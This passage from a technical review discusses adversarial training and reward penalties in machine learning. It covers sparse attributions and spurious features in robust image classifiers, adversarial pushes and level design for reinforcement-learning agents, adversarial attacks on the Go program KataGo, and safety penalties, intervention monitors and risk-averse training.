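Duan, Chen and colleagues, in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, added noise to the pixels with the highest attributions or covered them up, and ℓ∞-trained networks failed easily under both treatments. When Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet-100, the adversarially trained network's error rate was about 70% with noise on the important pixels and 41% with the important regions covered. The ordinary network did better when its important regions were covered. On CIFAR-100, however, the adversarially trained network was more robust than the ordinary one under both treatments even though its attributions were also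 sparser, so sparsity alone doesn't predict fragility.

Chen and colleagues also tried to undo the narrowing by rewarding the network, during adversarial training, for having gradients that pointed in the same direction as an ordinary network's. At the strongest setting, the Gini index on ImageNet-100 fell from 0.933 to 0.694. Accuracy against the original type of attack fell only from 33.3% to 31.2%, and accuracy on untouched images rose slightly. The method also reduced the error rate to around 10% under noise on the important pixels and to 24% under covering.

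Much of the narrowing on ImageNet-100 was therefore unnecessary for resisting the attacker. It is less certain that using more pixels made the network sturdier, because the added term also gave it information about which pixels an ordinary network uses. The adversarially trained network also did worse than the ordinary one even when the noise fell on randomly chosen pixels, so its dependence on a few important pixels may not fully explain its worse performance.

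Some loss of information is unavoidable when the attack budget is too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) analyses models trained against changes big enough to turn a member of one class into another. If the attacker can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, the training label stays 3, so the network learns to ignore the strokes that distinguish the two digits. It can fit the training data only if they leave out some of the images that people would label differently. Experiments on MNIST found features that survive such large changes and still predict the label on new test images. A network can therefore score well on a test even though it has stopped responding to changes that matter.

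### Does the network keep the right features?

Suppose the classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them was trained on photographs where cow shape and grass always occur together, so the features for them always have the same value. The classifier can put a weight of 1 on shape or 0.5 on each, and both work equally well on untouched images.

An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights, which is ε for both the classifier that uses shape alone and the one that uses shape and grass. An ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin by ε for the first classifier but only 0.71ε for the second, because the attacker has to split a fixed budget between two features. Training against an ℓ2 attacker therefore favours the classifier that uses both features. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker can also favour using grass if the grass feature has larger values than the shape feature.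 If they are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on grass alone gives the same margin, and the attacker lowers it by only ε/3.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, made this argument for linear regression. For normally distributed data, they proved that the average squared error under attack is

0.36σ² + (0.80σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

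where σ is the typical error without an attacker and ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights, measured in the way that matches the attacker's limit. A model can lower this total by accepting a slightly larger σ in return for smaller weights, and spurious features make that possible. In their simulations, which had two core features and three spurious ones, a larger budget increased reliance on the spurious features under an ℓ2 attacker. The same happened when they limited the sum of the attacker's changes (ℓ1). It happened under an ℓ∞ attacker only when they scaled the spurious features up.

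They then compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, with ordinary ones. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or chosen at random. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy, relative to same-class backgrounds, by more than they did for the ordinary network in nine of the ten ℓ2 models but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. For one ℓ2 model trained against large perturbations, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

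Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on images of land birds and water birds, after retraining only the last layer of each network. In 95% of the training images, the birds appeared on the matching background. Switching the backgrounds hurt all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models more than it hurt the ordinary networks.

The evidence is therefore strong for ℓ2 and weak for ℓ∞. For ℓ∞, five or six models out of ten is about what chance would give, although the gaps tended to grow with the budget. Moayeri and colleagues also report that adversarially trained models lost a larger share of their accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual settings. They attribute this to spurious features, but ObjectNet also shows objects from different angles, which changes how the objects themselves look.

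ℓ2 training most clearly increases reliance on backgrounds, but it doesn't make attributions sparser. An ℓ2-trained network gives peripheral cues more weight, whereas Easterbrook's aroused animal loses them. The network becomes less reliable when the background changes because it uses too much of the input.

ℓ∞ training can even reduce reliance on spurious features, according to Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They studied linear classifiers with one core feature and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training and how well each feature separated the two classes. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the result. The test data contained equal numbers of cases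 where the spurious feature agreed and disagreed with the label.

Both kinds of perturbation lowered test accuracy when the spurious feature nearly always agreed with the label and separated the classes better than the core feature. But ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the agreement was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes better. Standard adversarial training on the same synthetic data gave a similar pattern.

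Chalasani and colleagues' notion of feature strength gives a rough explanation. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1, and the spurious feature has values of the same size but agrees with the label only 60% of the time, which gives it a strength of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An attack that reduces each feature's strength by 0.01 removes 1% of the core feature's strength and 5% of the spurious feature's, so training shifts towards the core feature. If the spurious feature instead agrees 95% of the time and its values are three times as large, its strength is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The same attack removes only about 0.4% of that, so training shifts towards the spurious feature.

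Wang and colleagues don't really contradict the earlier work. In their main calculations, all features have the same variance, so a feature that separates the classes better also has larger values, the condition Moayeri and colleagues had already identified for ℓ∞. Wang and colleagues add the role of moderate bias. How much it matters in practice is unknown, because the calculations use a tiny budget of 0.01 and the experiments use only synthetic data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images.

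### Learning new tasks

A 2020 study by Salman and colleagues, cited by Moayeri and colleagues, found that adversarially trained ImageNet models reached higher accuracy on new tasks than ordinary models did, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial training makes networks inflexible in general, because inflexible networks should be poor starting points for learning something else.

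They cite the same study for the adversarial training of the twenty classifiers they tested, so greater reliance on backgrounds and better transfer can apparently go together. In a typical transfer test, the network trains on examples of the new task and the test images come from the same source, so using the background does no harm. In the bird test, the network also trained on new examples, but in many of the test images the bird and background no longer matched as they had in training. Good transfer is evidence that the network has kept features that are useful for learning, but not that it will cope with a change without further training.

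### What Atari agents respond to

All the evidence so far comes from models that label or predict, rather than from policies, which choose actions. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared ordinary agents for Atari games with agents trained to withstand changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel.

In three games, Korkmaz searched for the smallest change to the screen that would make an agent prefer a different action. Korkmaz then used a Fourier transform to split each change into low frequencies (broad, smooth variations across the screen) and high frequencies (fine detail). For the adversarially trained agents, more of the change lay in the low frequencies. Korkmaz concludes that these agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes. The spectrum alone can't show that they are more fragile overall, because it doesn't measure how large the change had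 to be.

In a second experiment, on four games, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and checked which action the agent then preferred. The pixel's score was the value the agent lost by switching, according to its own estimates for the original screen, so a pixel scored zero if the action stayed the same. Korkmaz measured sparsity by dividing the sum of the scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of that ratio is the number of equally important pixels that would give the same result:

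| Game | Ordinary agent | Adversarially trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,890 | 420 |
| BankHeist | 1,480 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,100 | 130 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The screens have 7,056 pixels, so these differences are large, but they don't establish that the adversarially trained agents use less of the screen. An agent that averages a hundred pixels to locate the ball uses all of them, yet blanking any single one may never change its action. Training an agent to keep the same action under small disturbances could produce this redundancy, and the map would then be sparse because the agent relies on many pixels at once.

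Korkmaz tried a second map, which scored each pixel by how much blanking it changed the agent's action probabilities, and found almost no difference in sparsity between the two kinds of agent. This is weak evidence against narrowing because the scores were cross-entropies, which equal the entropy of the original policy plus a term for the change. Every pixel therefore scores at least the policy's entropy, even if blanking it does nothing, and this shared minimum can hide the differences between pixels.

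The locations of the sensitive pixels are also hard to interpret. In Freeway, the ordinary agent was sensitive to pixels in the area where it moves, while the adversarially trained agent's sensitive pixels formed a regular grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates an agent's vulnerabilities from the features that matter to the game. But in RoadRunner, the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels lay in a part of the screen it can't visit, and in BankHeist the two agents had similar patterns.

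## Agents trained against adversaries in games and control tasks

Researchers have to test directly whether an agent will cope with a distribution shift, because a map of which pixels it responds to, like those for the Atari games, can't show this. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods for helping agents generalise by the part of the task they alter, such as the agent's observations, how its surroundings respond to its actions, or the rewards. The same alterations can also serve as tests, so researchers can train an agent on one kind and test it on another.

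Researchers have trained agents against adversaries that alter the pixels on the screen, push the agents' bodies, play against them or build the levels they have to solve. Most of this work dates from before 2025.

### Altered pixels

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained with two methods designed to resist small pixel changes. One method, SA-DDQN, finds the worst screen within the allowed changes and penalises the network unless its preferred action still has the highest estimated value on that screen by a set margin. The other, RADIAL, calculates the range each action's estimated value could take under the allowed changes and penalises overlap between the preferred action's range and the others. Both methods apply the penalty when updating the network and leave the game's rewards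 unchanged.

Korkmaz then changed the screen in six ways that were not tailored to any particular agent: altering the brightness and contrast, adding compression artefacts, changing the perspective, blurring, rotating and shifting. The changes were small. In BankHeist, the rotation was 1.4 degrees and the shift was one pixel in each direction. Korkmaz measured what share of an agent's usual score, counted from the game's minimum, was lost under each change.

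The first comparison covered BankHeist and Pong and used settings that nearly always ruined the ordinary agents' scores. Across six changes, two games and three agents, the agents lost at least 95% of their score in 32 of 36 cases, which left little room for differences between them. In each of the other four cases, an adversarially trained agent lost less than the ordinary one. The largest gap was for blurring in BankHeist, where the SA-DDQN agent lost 0.3% of its score and the ordinary agent lost 98%.

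The evidence against adversarial training comes from a second comparison, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes and found that the ordinary agents coped with a wider range. Adding any amount from 3.1 to 20 to every pixel's brightness, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255, destroyed almost all of the adversarially trained agent's score but barely affected the ordinary agent's.

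Training an agent to resist small pixel changes could make it worse at handling changes in brightness, as a simple linear example shows. Suppose one feature is the difference between two neighbouring pixels, another is the value of a single pixel, and both are equally informative. An attacker who can change each pixel by 1 can change the difference by 2 but the single pixel by only 1, so adversarial training favours the single pixel. But brightening the whole screen by 20 changes the single pixel by 20 and leaves the difference unchanged.

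Korkmaz's related explanation is that pixel attacks mostly add fine detail, so training against them leaves an agent more vulnerable to other kinds of change. This is consistent with blurring, which removes fine detail, having little effect on the SA-DDQN agent. But the same blurring reduced the RADIAL agent's score in BankHeist by 98.5%, and compression artefacts, which also remove fine detail, ruined all three agents' performance. The evidence covers only two games and the first comparison was mixed, so the finding that adversarial training reduces tolerance of natural changes is fairly well supported for brightness but uncertain for the other changes.

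A more recent method puts the disturbance inside the network. In *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and Zhang (2025) train two agents of the same design, each with an encoder that turns the screen into an internal representation and a policy that acts on it. The two encoders represent the same screen differently. Each agent learns to keep its own decisions stable despite this difference, while making the difference disrupt the other agent's decisions as much as possible. This is meant to make both policies ignore features, such as the background colour, that can change without affecting the task.

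Xie and Zhang report that this improved performance on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, especially at the hard setting. Their theory is weaker support for the method than the game results. They prove that an agent's average return over all levels is at least its average return on the training levels minus 2*r*(1 − *M*)/(1 − γ), where *r* is the largest possible reward at one step and *M* is the probability that a randomly drawn level belongs to the training set. With *r* = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns always lie between −100 and 100. If the training set covers 90% of levels, the average over all levels can be at most 20 points below the training average. If it covers 1%, the limit is 198 points, almost the full 200-point range of possible returns.

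### Pushes and pulls

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control simulated bodies while a second agent, the adversary, pushed those bodies. The bodies were a pole balanced on a cart, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary could push only at chosen points, such as the hopper's foot, and its reward was exactly what the learner lost. The two agents took turns training, each against a fixed version of the other. The baseline used the same learning algorithm without an adversary. The researchers trained 50 policies per task with each method.

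Even without an adversary pushing them at test time, the adversarially trained policies had higher average scores on the four harder bodies. The best policies from each method had closer scores. Adversarial training raised the best score from 5,093 to 5,444 for HalfCheetah and from 5,418 to 5,854 for the walker, but lowered it slightly for the swimmer (358 to 354) and the hopper (3,614 to 3,590). Some of the average improvement therefore probably came from fewer bad training runs.

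Pinto and colleagues also changed the mass of the bodies and the friction of the ground after training. Contrary to what threat rigidity would predict, the adversarially trained policies generalised better to new masses and lost less performance when the friction changed. When they changed both at once for the hopper and HalfCheetah, these policies scored higher for most combinations.

The result makes sense because a change in mass acts much like an extra force, so an agent that has practised against many pushes has in effect practised with a heavier body. Leaving gravity aside, a force *F* accelerates a body of mass *m* + Δ at *a*, where (*m* + Δ)*a* = *F*. This rearranges to *ma* = *F* − Δ*a*, so the heavier body moves exactly as the original would if something pushed back with a force of Δ*a*. For example, a 4 kg torso needs 8 newtons to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. A 3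 kg torso needs only 6 newtons, but it needs 8 if an adversary pushes against it with 2.

These experiments don't show that an adversary had to choose the pushes, because the baseline agent received none. Pinto and colleagues argue that a learned adversary is better than a random one because it finds the pushes that make the agent fail, and that an agent could overfit to an adversary that never changes. But random pushes of the same strength might have produced some or all of the improvement.

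The adversary also has to be weak enough for the learner to succeed. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a hopper against an adversary that twisted its joints. They raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the hopper's over the first 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary reached full strength, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The trained policy also did poorly when the researchers changed the hopper's mass and the friction.

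### Opponents at the Go board

Go programs face an adversary from the start, because they learn by playing against copies of themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether this had made KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, hard to exploit. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and more search generally makes it stronger. With 4,096 search steps (called visits) per move, it was much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games.

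Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, even with KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000. The second figure represents only seven wins, so the true rate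 could plausibly be from about 7% to 33%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had trained later versions on more of the troublesome positions. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

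The third defence used a different network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might fail to track a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. The table shows how newly trained or further-trained attackers did against each defence.

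| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Earlier attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Earlier attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
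| Nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and the new attacker hardly ever won at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended program 97% of the time. But attackers could usually still beat the defender with a fraction of its computing power. The last attacker in the sequence used 26% as much computing power as the program it beat, and the new one used less than 5%.

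All the successful attacks in the table except the first used some form of ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues call these differences subtle to humans, who find the versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo didn't generalise smoothly between them, even after thousands of games in which recognising a ring decided the result. It seems to have learned about the rings it faced in training but not the general idea, which a novice can pick up from an explanation.

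This is narrow, but the original weakness was already there after ordinary self-play, before any adversarial training, and training on attacks reduced it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent with the same way of thinking may discourage exploration, so neither side ever tests the other's judgement of rings. The new kind of attack against the December 2023 version doesn't involve rings. Its success doesn't show that adversarial training created a second weakness, because the attack may exploit one that was already there.

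### Levels that someone can solve

An adversary that builds the levels has even more power than one that plays in them. If it is trained only to minimise the learner's reward, its simplest solution is to wall off the goal. Every attempt then scores zero, so every action has an advantage of zero and the learner has nothing to learn from. Every policy also has a worst-case score of zero, so choosing policies by their worst case does not favour skilled ones.

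Dennis and colleagues avoid this by adding a second agent that attempts the same levels. They reward the adversary for the learner's regret, which is the second agent's return minus the learner's. The learner tries to reduce this gap, while the second agent and the adversary try to increase it. They call the method PAIRED. Here is how regret would rank four made-up levels in which faster solutions earn more:

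| Level | Second agent's return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Long maze | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises reward would choose the walled-off goal, whereas one that maximises regret would choose the short detour, the easiest level that the learner still does badly on. Once the learner masters detours, they produce less regret and the adversary would switch to the long maze, so the levels get harder as the learner improves.

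Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy with the smallest worst-case regret will succeed on every level where success is possible, under two conditions. Some policy must be able to do this, and the gap in reward between success and failure must be larger than the differences in reward among successes or among failures. PAIRED finds such a policy if its three agents reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and second agent jointly play as well as they can against the learner, but training is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

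In the main experiment, the adversary placed the walls, the goal and the learner's starting point on a grid, and the learner could see only the area near it. The researchers then tested the learners on human-designed levels without further training, which is known as zero-shot transfer. In the hardest two, which they named Labyrinth and Maze, the success rates were:

| Training levels | Labyrinth | Maze |
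|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Built to minimise reward | 10% | 0% |
| Built to maximise regret | 40% | 18% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from only five trained agents, with ten attempts per agent. The hopper experiment gave a similar result. A regret-maximising adversary at full strength kept the task feasible, and the hopper trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction than the hopper whose reward had fallen to zero.

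*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), shows that an adversary can select levels instead of learning to build them. In their method, a program generates levels at random and the learner tries them without training on them. The program estimates the regret on each level, for instance by comparing the best score the learner has ever achieved there with the score it now expects. It stores the levels with the highest estimates, and the learner trains only on those. Jiang and colleagues left out the other levels on theoretical grounds, because training on them can draw the learner towards policies that do well in unstructured levels but badly in difficult ones.

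Agents trained on selected random levels did significantly better on unseen mazes than agents trained on all the random levels. After fewer than 250 million training steps, they also did better than agents trained with PAIRED for 3 billion steps.

The second test was a car-racing game in which the learner sees only part of the track. After training on generated tracks, the agents drove on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits, which were too complex for the generator to produce. Agents trained on random tracks drove moderately well, and those trained on selected random tracks drove best. Agents trained with PAIRED drove worse than those trained on random tracks. PAIRED's adversary found tracks that happened to suit the second agent, so regret stayed high while the tracks became simpler, and the learner drove badly even on easy ones. Letting PAIRED store and replay its high-regret tracks helped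 considerably, but its agents still drove worse than those trained on random tracks.

### Variety and hostility

These results might suggest that whether an agent's skills broaden depends more on the variety of its adversaries than on their hostility. The Go experiments fit this reading. Each of the nine attackers started from the previous one, and all nine exploited the same basic weakness. KataGo faced many hostile opponents with little variety among them, and it learned to beat those opponents more than to handle rings in general. Tseng and colleagues name diversity in training as one of the main gaps in current defences and suggest methods that maintain a population of strategies. But their own experiments don't include such a population, and training the attackers over the nine rounds already took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

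The level-building experiments are harder to reconcile with it. Agents trained on random levels, which are varied but not hostile, never solved Labyrinth or Maze. Dennis and colleagues also trained learners against a population of reward-minimising adversaries, and these learners could solve mazes about as long as learners trained on random levels could. Having many adversaries doesn't help if they are all rewarded for building levels that can't be solved.

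The most informative comparison is between random levels and random levels selected to target the learner's weaknesses, because both come from the same generator. Selection reduces the variety of the training levels, but it improved performance on unseen mazes and tracks. Some adversarial pressure therefore helped in these tasks, as long as the levels remained solvable.

PAIRED and the selection method both look for levels with high regret, but the selection method, which drew on a broad supply of random levels, did better. This seems to favour variety, but the selection method may also have done better because it adapts faster. It can switch to any stored level as soon as the learner's weaknesses change, while PAIRED's adversary has to learn gradually to build new ones. Jiang and colleagues also warn that random generation may rarely produce useful levels in more complex tasks, where an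 adversary that learns to build them could do better.

The experiments with pixels and forces suggest a simpler explanation, which is that an agent copes with changes that resemble those it trained on. The walkers trained with pushes coped with new masses because a push resembles a heavier torso. Agents trained on tiny independent changes to pixels failed when the screen got brighter, which is a different kind of change. The agents that raced on Formula 1 circuits hadn't trained on whole circuits, but their random training tracks sometimes contained the same hairpin bends. On this account, variety helps because it makes training more likely to include something like the test.

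Separating these explanations would take experiments that change one factor at a time. An experiment with the walkers could compare learned pushes with random pushes of the same strength. An experiment in Go could train two copies of KataGo for the same number of games, one against nine attackers that each started from scratch and the other against nine that each started from the previous attacker.

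## Agents trained with penalties in games and control tasks

Penalties are easier to isolate than adversaries, because an experimenter can change one number in the reward without changing the rest of the task. The simplest change is to add the same constant to the reward at every step. For agents that estimate the value of each action, a negative constant should encourage exploration and a positive one should discourage it. Sun and colleagues tested this prediction on a range of simulated tasks.

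### Changing only the constant

The cleanest test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or push an object to one. Sun and colleagues compared the standard version of the task, which gives the arm 0 at the target and −1 at every other step, with a version that gives +1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. Success is worth one point more than failure in both versions, so the only difference is whether the agent loses points for failing or gains them for succeeding. The agents rewarded for succeeding learned much more slowly, although each condition had only four runs.

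The largest quantified effect was in Humanoid, a task in which a simulated human-like body learns to move forward. Good agents earn about 5 points per step in this task. Subtracting 5 from every reward raised final performance by about 60%, while adding 5 slowed learning and lowered the final score. The subtraction may have changed which policy was best as well as how the agent explored. In the usual version of Humanoid, the body earns 5 points per step just for staying upright, and the attempt ends if it falls, so subtracting 5 cancels the reward for standing still.

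The benefit of the negative constant depended on how much exploration a task needed. Agents with the constant did about as well as agents that simply made occasional random moves in mazes up to 10 squares wide, but the constant helped in mazes 15 and 20 squares wide.

Sun and colleagues also tested random network distillation, a method that encourages agents to explore by giving them a bonus for unfamiliar situations. At the start of training, everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus is close to 1 everywhere and acts like a positive constant. In five tasks, four of them navigation problems on a grid, value-estimating agents with this bonus did worse than agents without it. When the researchers added a negative constant to keep the bonus from rising above zero, the agents with the bonus did better than those without it. Constants between −1 and −2.5 worked well. Much more negative constants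 kept the agents exploring for so long that they learned more slowly.

The results reversed for agents that learned from a fixed record of 10,000 steps. A positive constant improved their learning and a negative one impaired it. The best size varied by task. Adding 8 was usually good enough, but one walking task went better with 50 and one hopping task with 1.

### How large a safety penalty needs to be

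A safety penalty applies only to particular outcomes, and it can be too small to change what an agent does. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of four positions in which the agent loses 1 point for every step. From the start, the agent can step straight into danger, which ends the attempt, or take two steps to the goal. If the penalty for stepping into danger is also 1 point, the agent does best to go there, because it loses 1 point instead of 2. The goal becomes the better choice only when the penalty for danger is above 2 points.

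For the general case, they propose a reward for entering danger of

(*R*min − *R*max) × *D*/*C*,

or *R*min if that is lower. *R*min and *R*max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. *D* is the longest time that any policy takes to finish, on average. *C*, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. It is 1 when actions always have their intended effect and falls towards 0 as chance takes over. In the chain, the formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2, which matches the direct calculation.

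Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty larger than this makes the best policy as safe as possible. They also claim that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe, but their own example contradicts this. Suppose moves in the chain go wrong 40% of the time. When a move from the start goes wrong, the agent ends up in the position it didn't choose, and when a move towards the goal goes wrong, it stays where it was. *C* falls to 0.2, so the formula gives a penalty of 10. But an agent that reaches the goal through the middle position loses only 1 + 1/0.6 = 2.67 points on average, so any penalty above 2.67 is enough. The researchers also report that a smaller penalty, based on controllability alone, produced safe policies in cases like this. The formula's penalty is large enough, but it can be several times larger than necessary.

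An oversized penalty can slow learning. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid that contained lava. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a quarter of the time a random action replaced the one it had chosen. The researchers varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5. The agent learned unsafe policies when the penalty was small and took longer to settle on a policy when it was large. The researchers also let the agent set its own penalty, equal to the gap between the lowest and highest values it had estimated so far, which balanced safety and learning time well.

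Unlike the cup robot, these agents all lost points for standing still. On the lava grid, waiting for 50 steps lost as many points as the largest penalty, and the theory assumes that an agent that never finishes loses points without limit. A harder task is more informative because its reward didn't penalize standing still. A simulated robot drove to a series of goals among hazards, and touching a hazard ended the attempt. The robot that set its own penalty still learned to reach the goals, and it failed far less often than robots trained with three standard methods. It also collected less reward, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe its policies as very risk-averse, with long detours around the hazards. One likely reason it kept moving is that it also got points for each bit of progress towards a goal, so moving was worthwhile even before it had mastered the task.

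### Penalties for coming close to danger

An agent learns from a penalty for harm only after the harm has happened, so some researchers penalise it for approaching danger instead. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, trained a simulated robot called HalfCheetah to run forward while keeping one part of its body within a set range of heights. A monitor checked each action before the robot took it and intervened if the action looked too risky. Training treated each intervention as the end of the attempt and applied a penalty. After training, the researchers tested the robot without the monitor.

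In tests with two kinds of monitor, a larger penalty always made the trained runner safer and lowered its score. It also made the runner safe earlier in training. The runner learned to be safe with any penalty above zero when the monitor planned 16 steps ahead, but it needed a fairly large penalty when the monitor looked only one step ahead.

Wagener and colleagues suggest that the short-sighted monitor sometimes intervened too late, when every available action would have triggered it. An agent may accept an unavoidable penalty in exchange for an earlier reward. Suppose a risky route earns 1 point now and leads to an unavoidable penalty *P* after *T* steps, while the other route earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risky route is worth 1 − 0.99ᵀ*P*. If the penalty comes after one step, about 1.01 points are enough to deter the agent. If it comes after 100 steps, the penalty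 must exceed about 2.7 points, and after 500 steps it must exceed about 152. Penalties that large make the training steps erratic. If the monitor always leaves the agent an action that won't trigger it, the best policy never triggers it, however small the penalty, because continuing never loses points in this setting.

A larger penalty still helps because training rarely finds the best policy. If the trained policy falls ε points short of the best one, removing the monitor raises its chance of becoming unsafe by at most ε/*P*, where *P* is the penalty. This chance gives more weight to the early steps of an attempt. For a shortfall of half a point, the limit is 50 percentage points with a penalty of 1 and 5 percentage points with a penalty of 10.

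The lower scores are weak evidence of narrowing. A HalfCheetah agent scores by moving forward quickly, so it may score lower only because it slows down to stay within the height range and avoid the penalty. The experiment measured reward and safety, but not how varied the agent's behaviour was or how it coped with new conditions.

In 2016, Lipton and colleagues introduced a method, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues summarise, that penalises an agent for predicted danger. A second network learns to predict the probability that the agent will reach a dangerous state within a fixed number of steps. Training multiplies this probability by a "fear factor" and subtracts the result from the value that the agent learns. For example, if an action would otherwise be worth 10 points, the predicted danger is 30% and the fear factor is 20, the action is worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, so the agent prefers a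 safe action worth 5. The agent gives up some reward for safety, and the amount depends on the fear factor and the accuracy of the predictions.

### Learning only from the worst attempts

Risk-averse training changes which attempts an agent learns from. Ordinary training aims for the highest average return, but in surgery or driving the worst outcomes may matter more. A common measure of the worst outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With 400 attempts and α = 5%, CVaR is the average of the worst 20.

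Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, used a maze with a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. Each step costs 1 point, up to a total of 32. A guard watches the short path in 20% of attempts and demands a payment that varies randomly around an average of 32 points. Most payments are smaller than that and a few are very large. The average cost of taking the short path is therefore 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, but in the worst 5% of attempts it averages about 76. If the short path takes 10 steps and the long one takes 20 (lengths chosen here for illustration), the returns are:

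| Behaviour | Average return | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Short path | −0.4 | −70 |
| Long path | −4 | −4 |
| Never reaching the target | −32 | −32 |

The short path is best on average. The long path is best by CVaR (conditional value at risk), which averages only the worst outcomes, and even wandering around until the points run out is better than the short path by that measure.

The standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of attempts and train the agent only on the worst 5%. In this maze, an agent trained this way failed to learn the long path. At times it took that path in up to half of its attempts, but those attempts were never among the worst 5%, so training discarded them all. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

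The learning rule makes the problem worse. It weights each of the worst 5% of attempts by its return minus the cutoff, which is the highest return in that group. This weight is never positive, so the agent learns only by making actions less likely. When the guard catches the agent, the update makes the short path less likely but doesn't favour the long path over wandering. In most training steps, none of the 20 worst attempts reached the guard or the target. They all scored −32, so the cutoff was also −32, every weight was zero, and the agent learned nothing.

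An agent in this position will almost certainly stay there. If at least a share β of its attempts tie for the worst return, the probability that it escapes within *n* training steps is at most *n* × exp(−2*N*(β − α)²), where *N* is the number of attempts per batch. With β = 25%, α = 5% and *N* = 400, the chance of escaping within a million steps is less than one in ten million. A bigger batch doesn't help, because it makes a lucky batch rarer. Starting from an ordinarily trained agent doesn't help either, because that agent already tends to take the short path.

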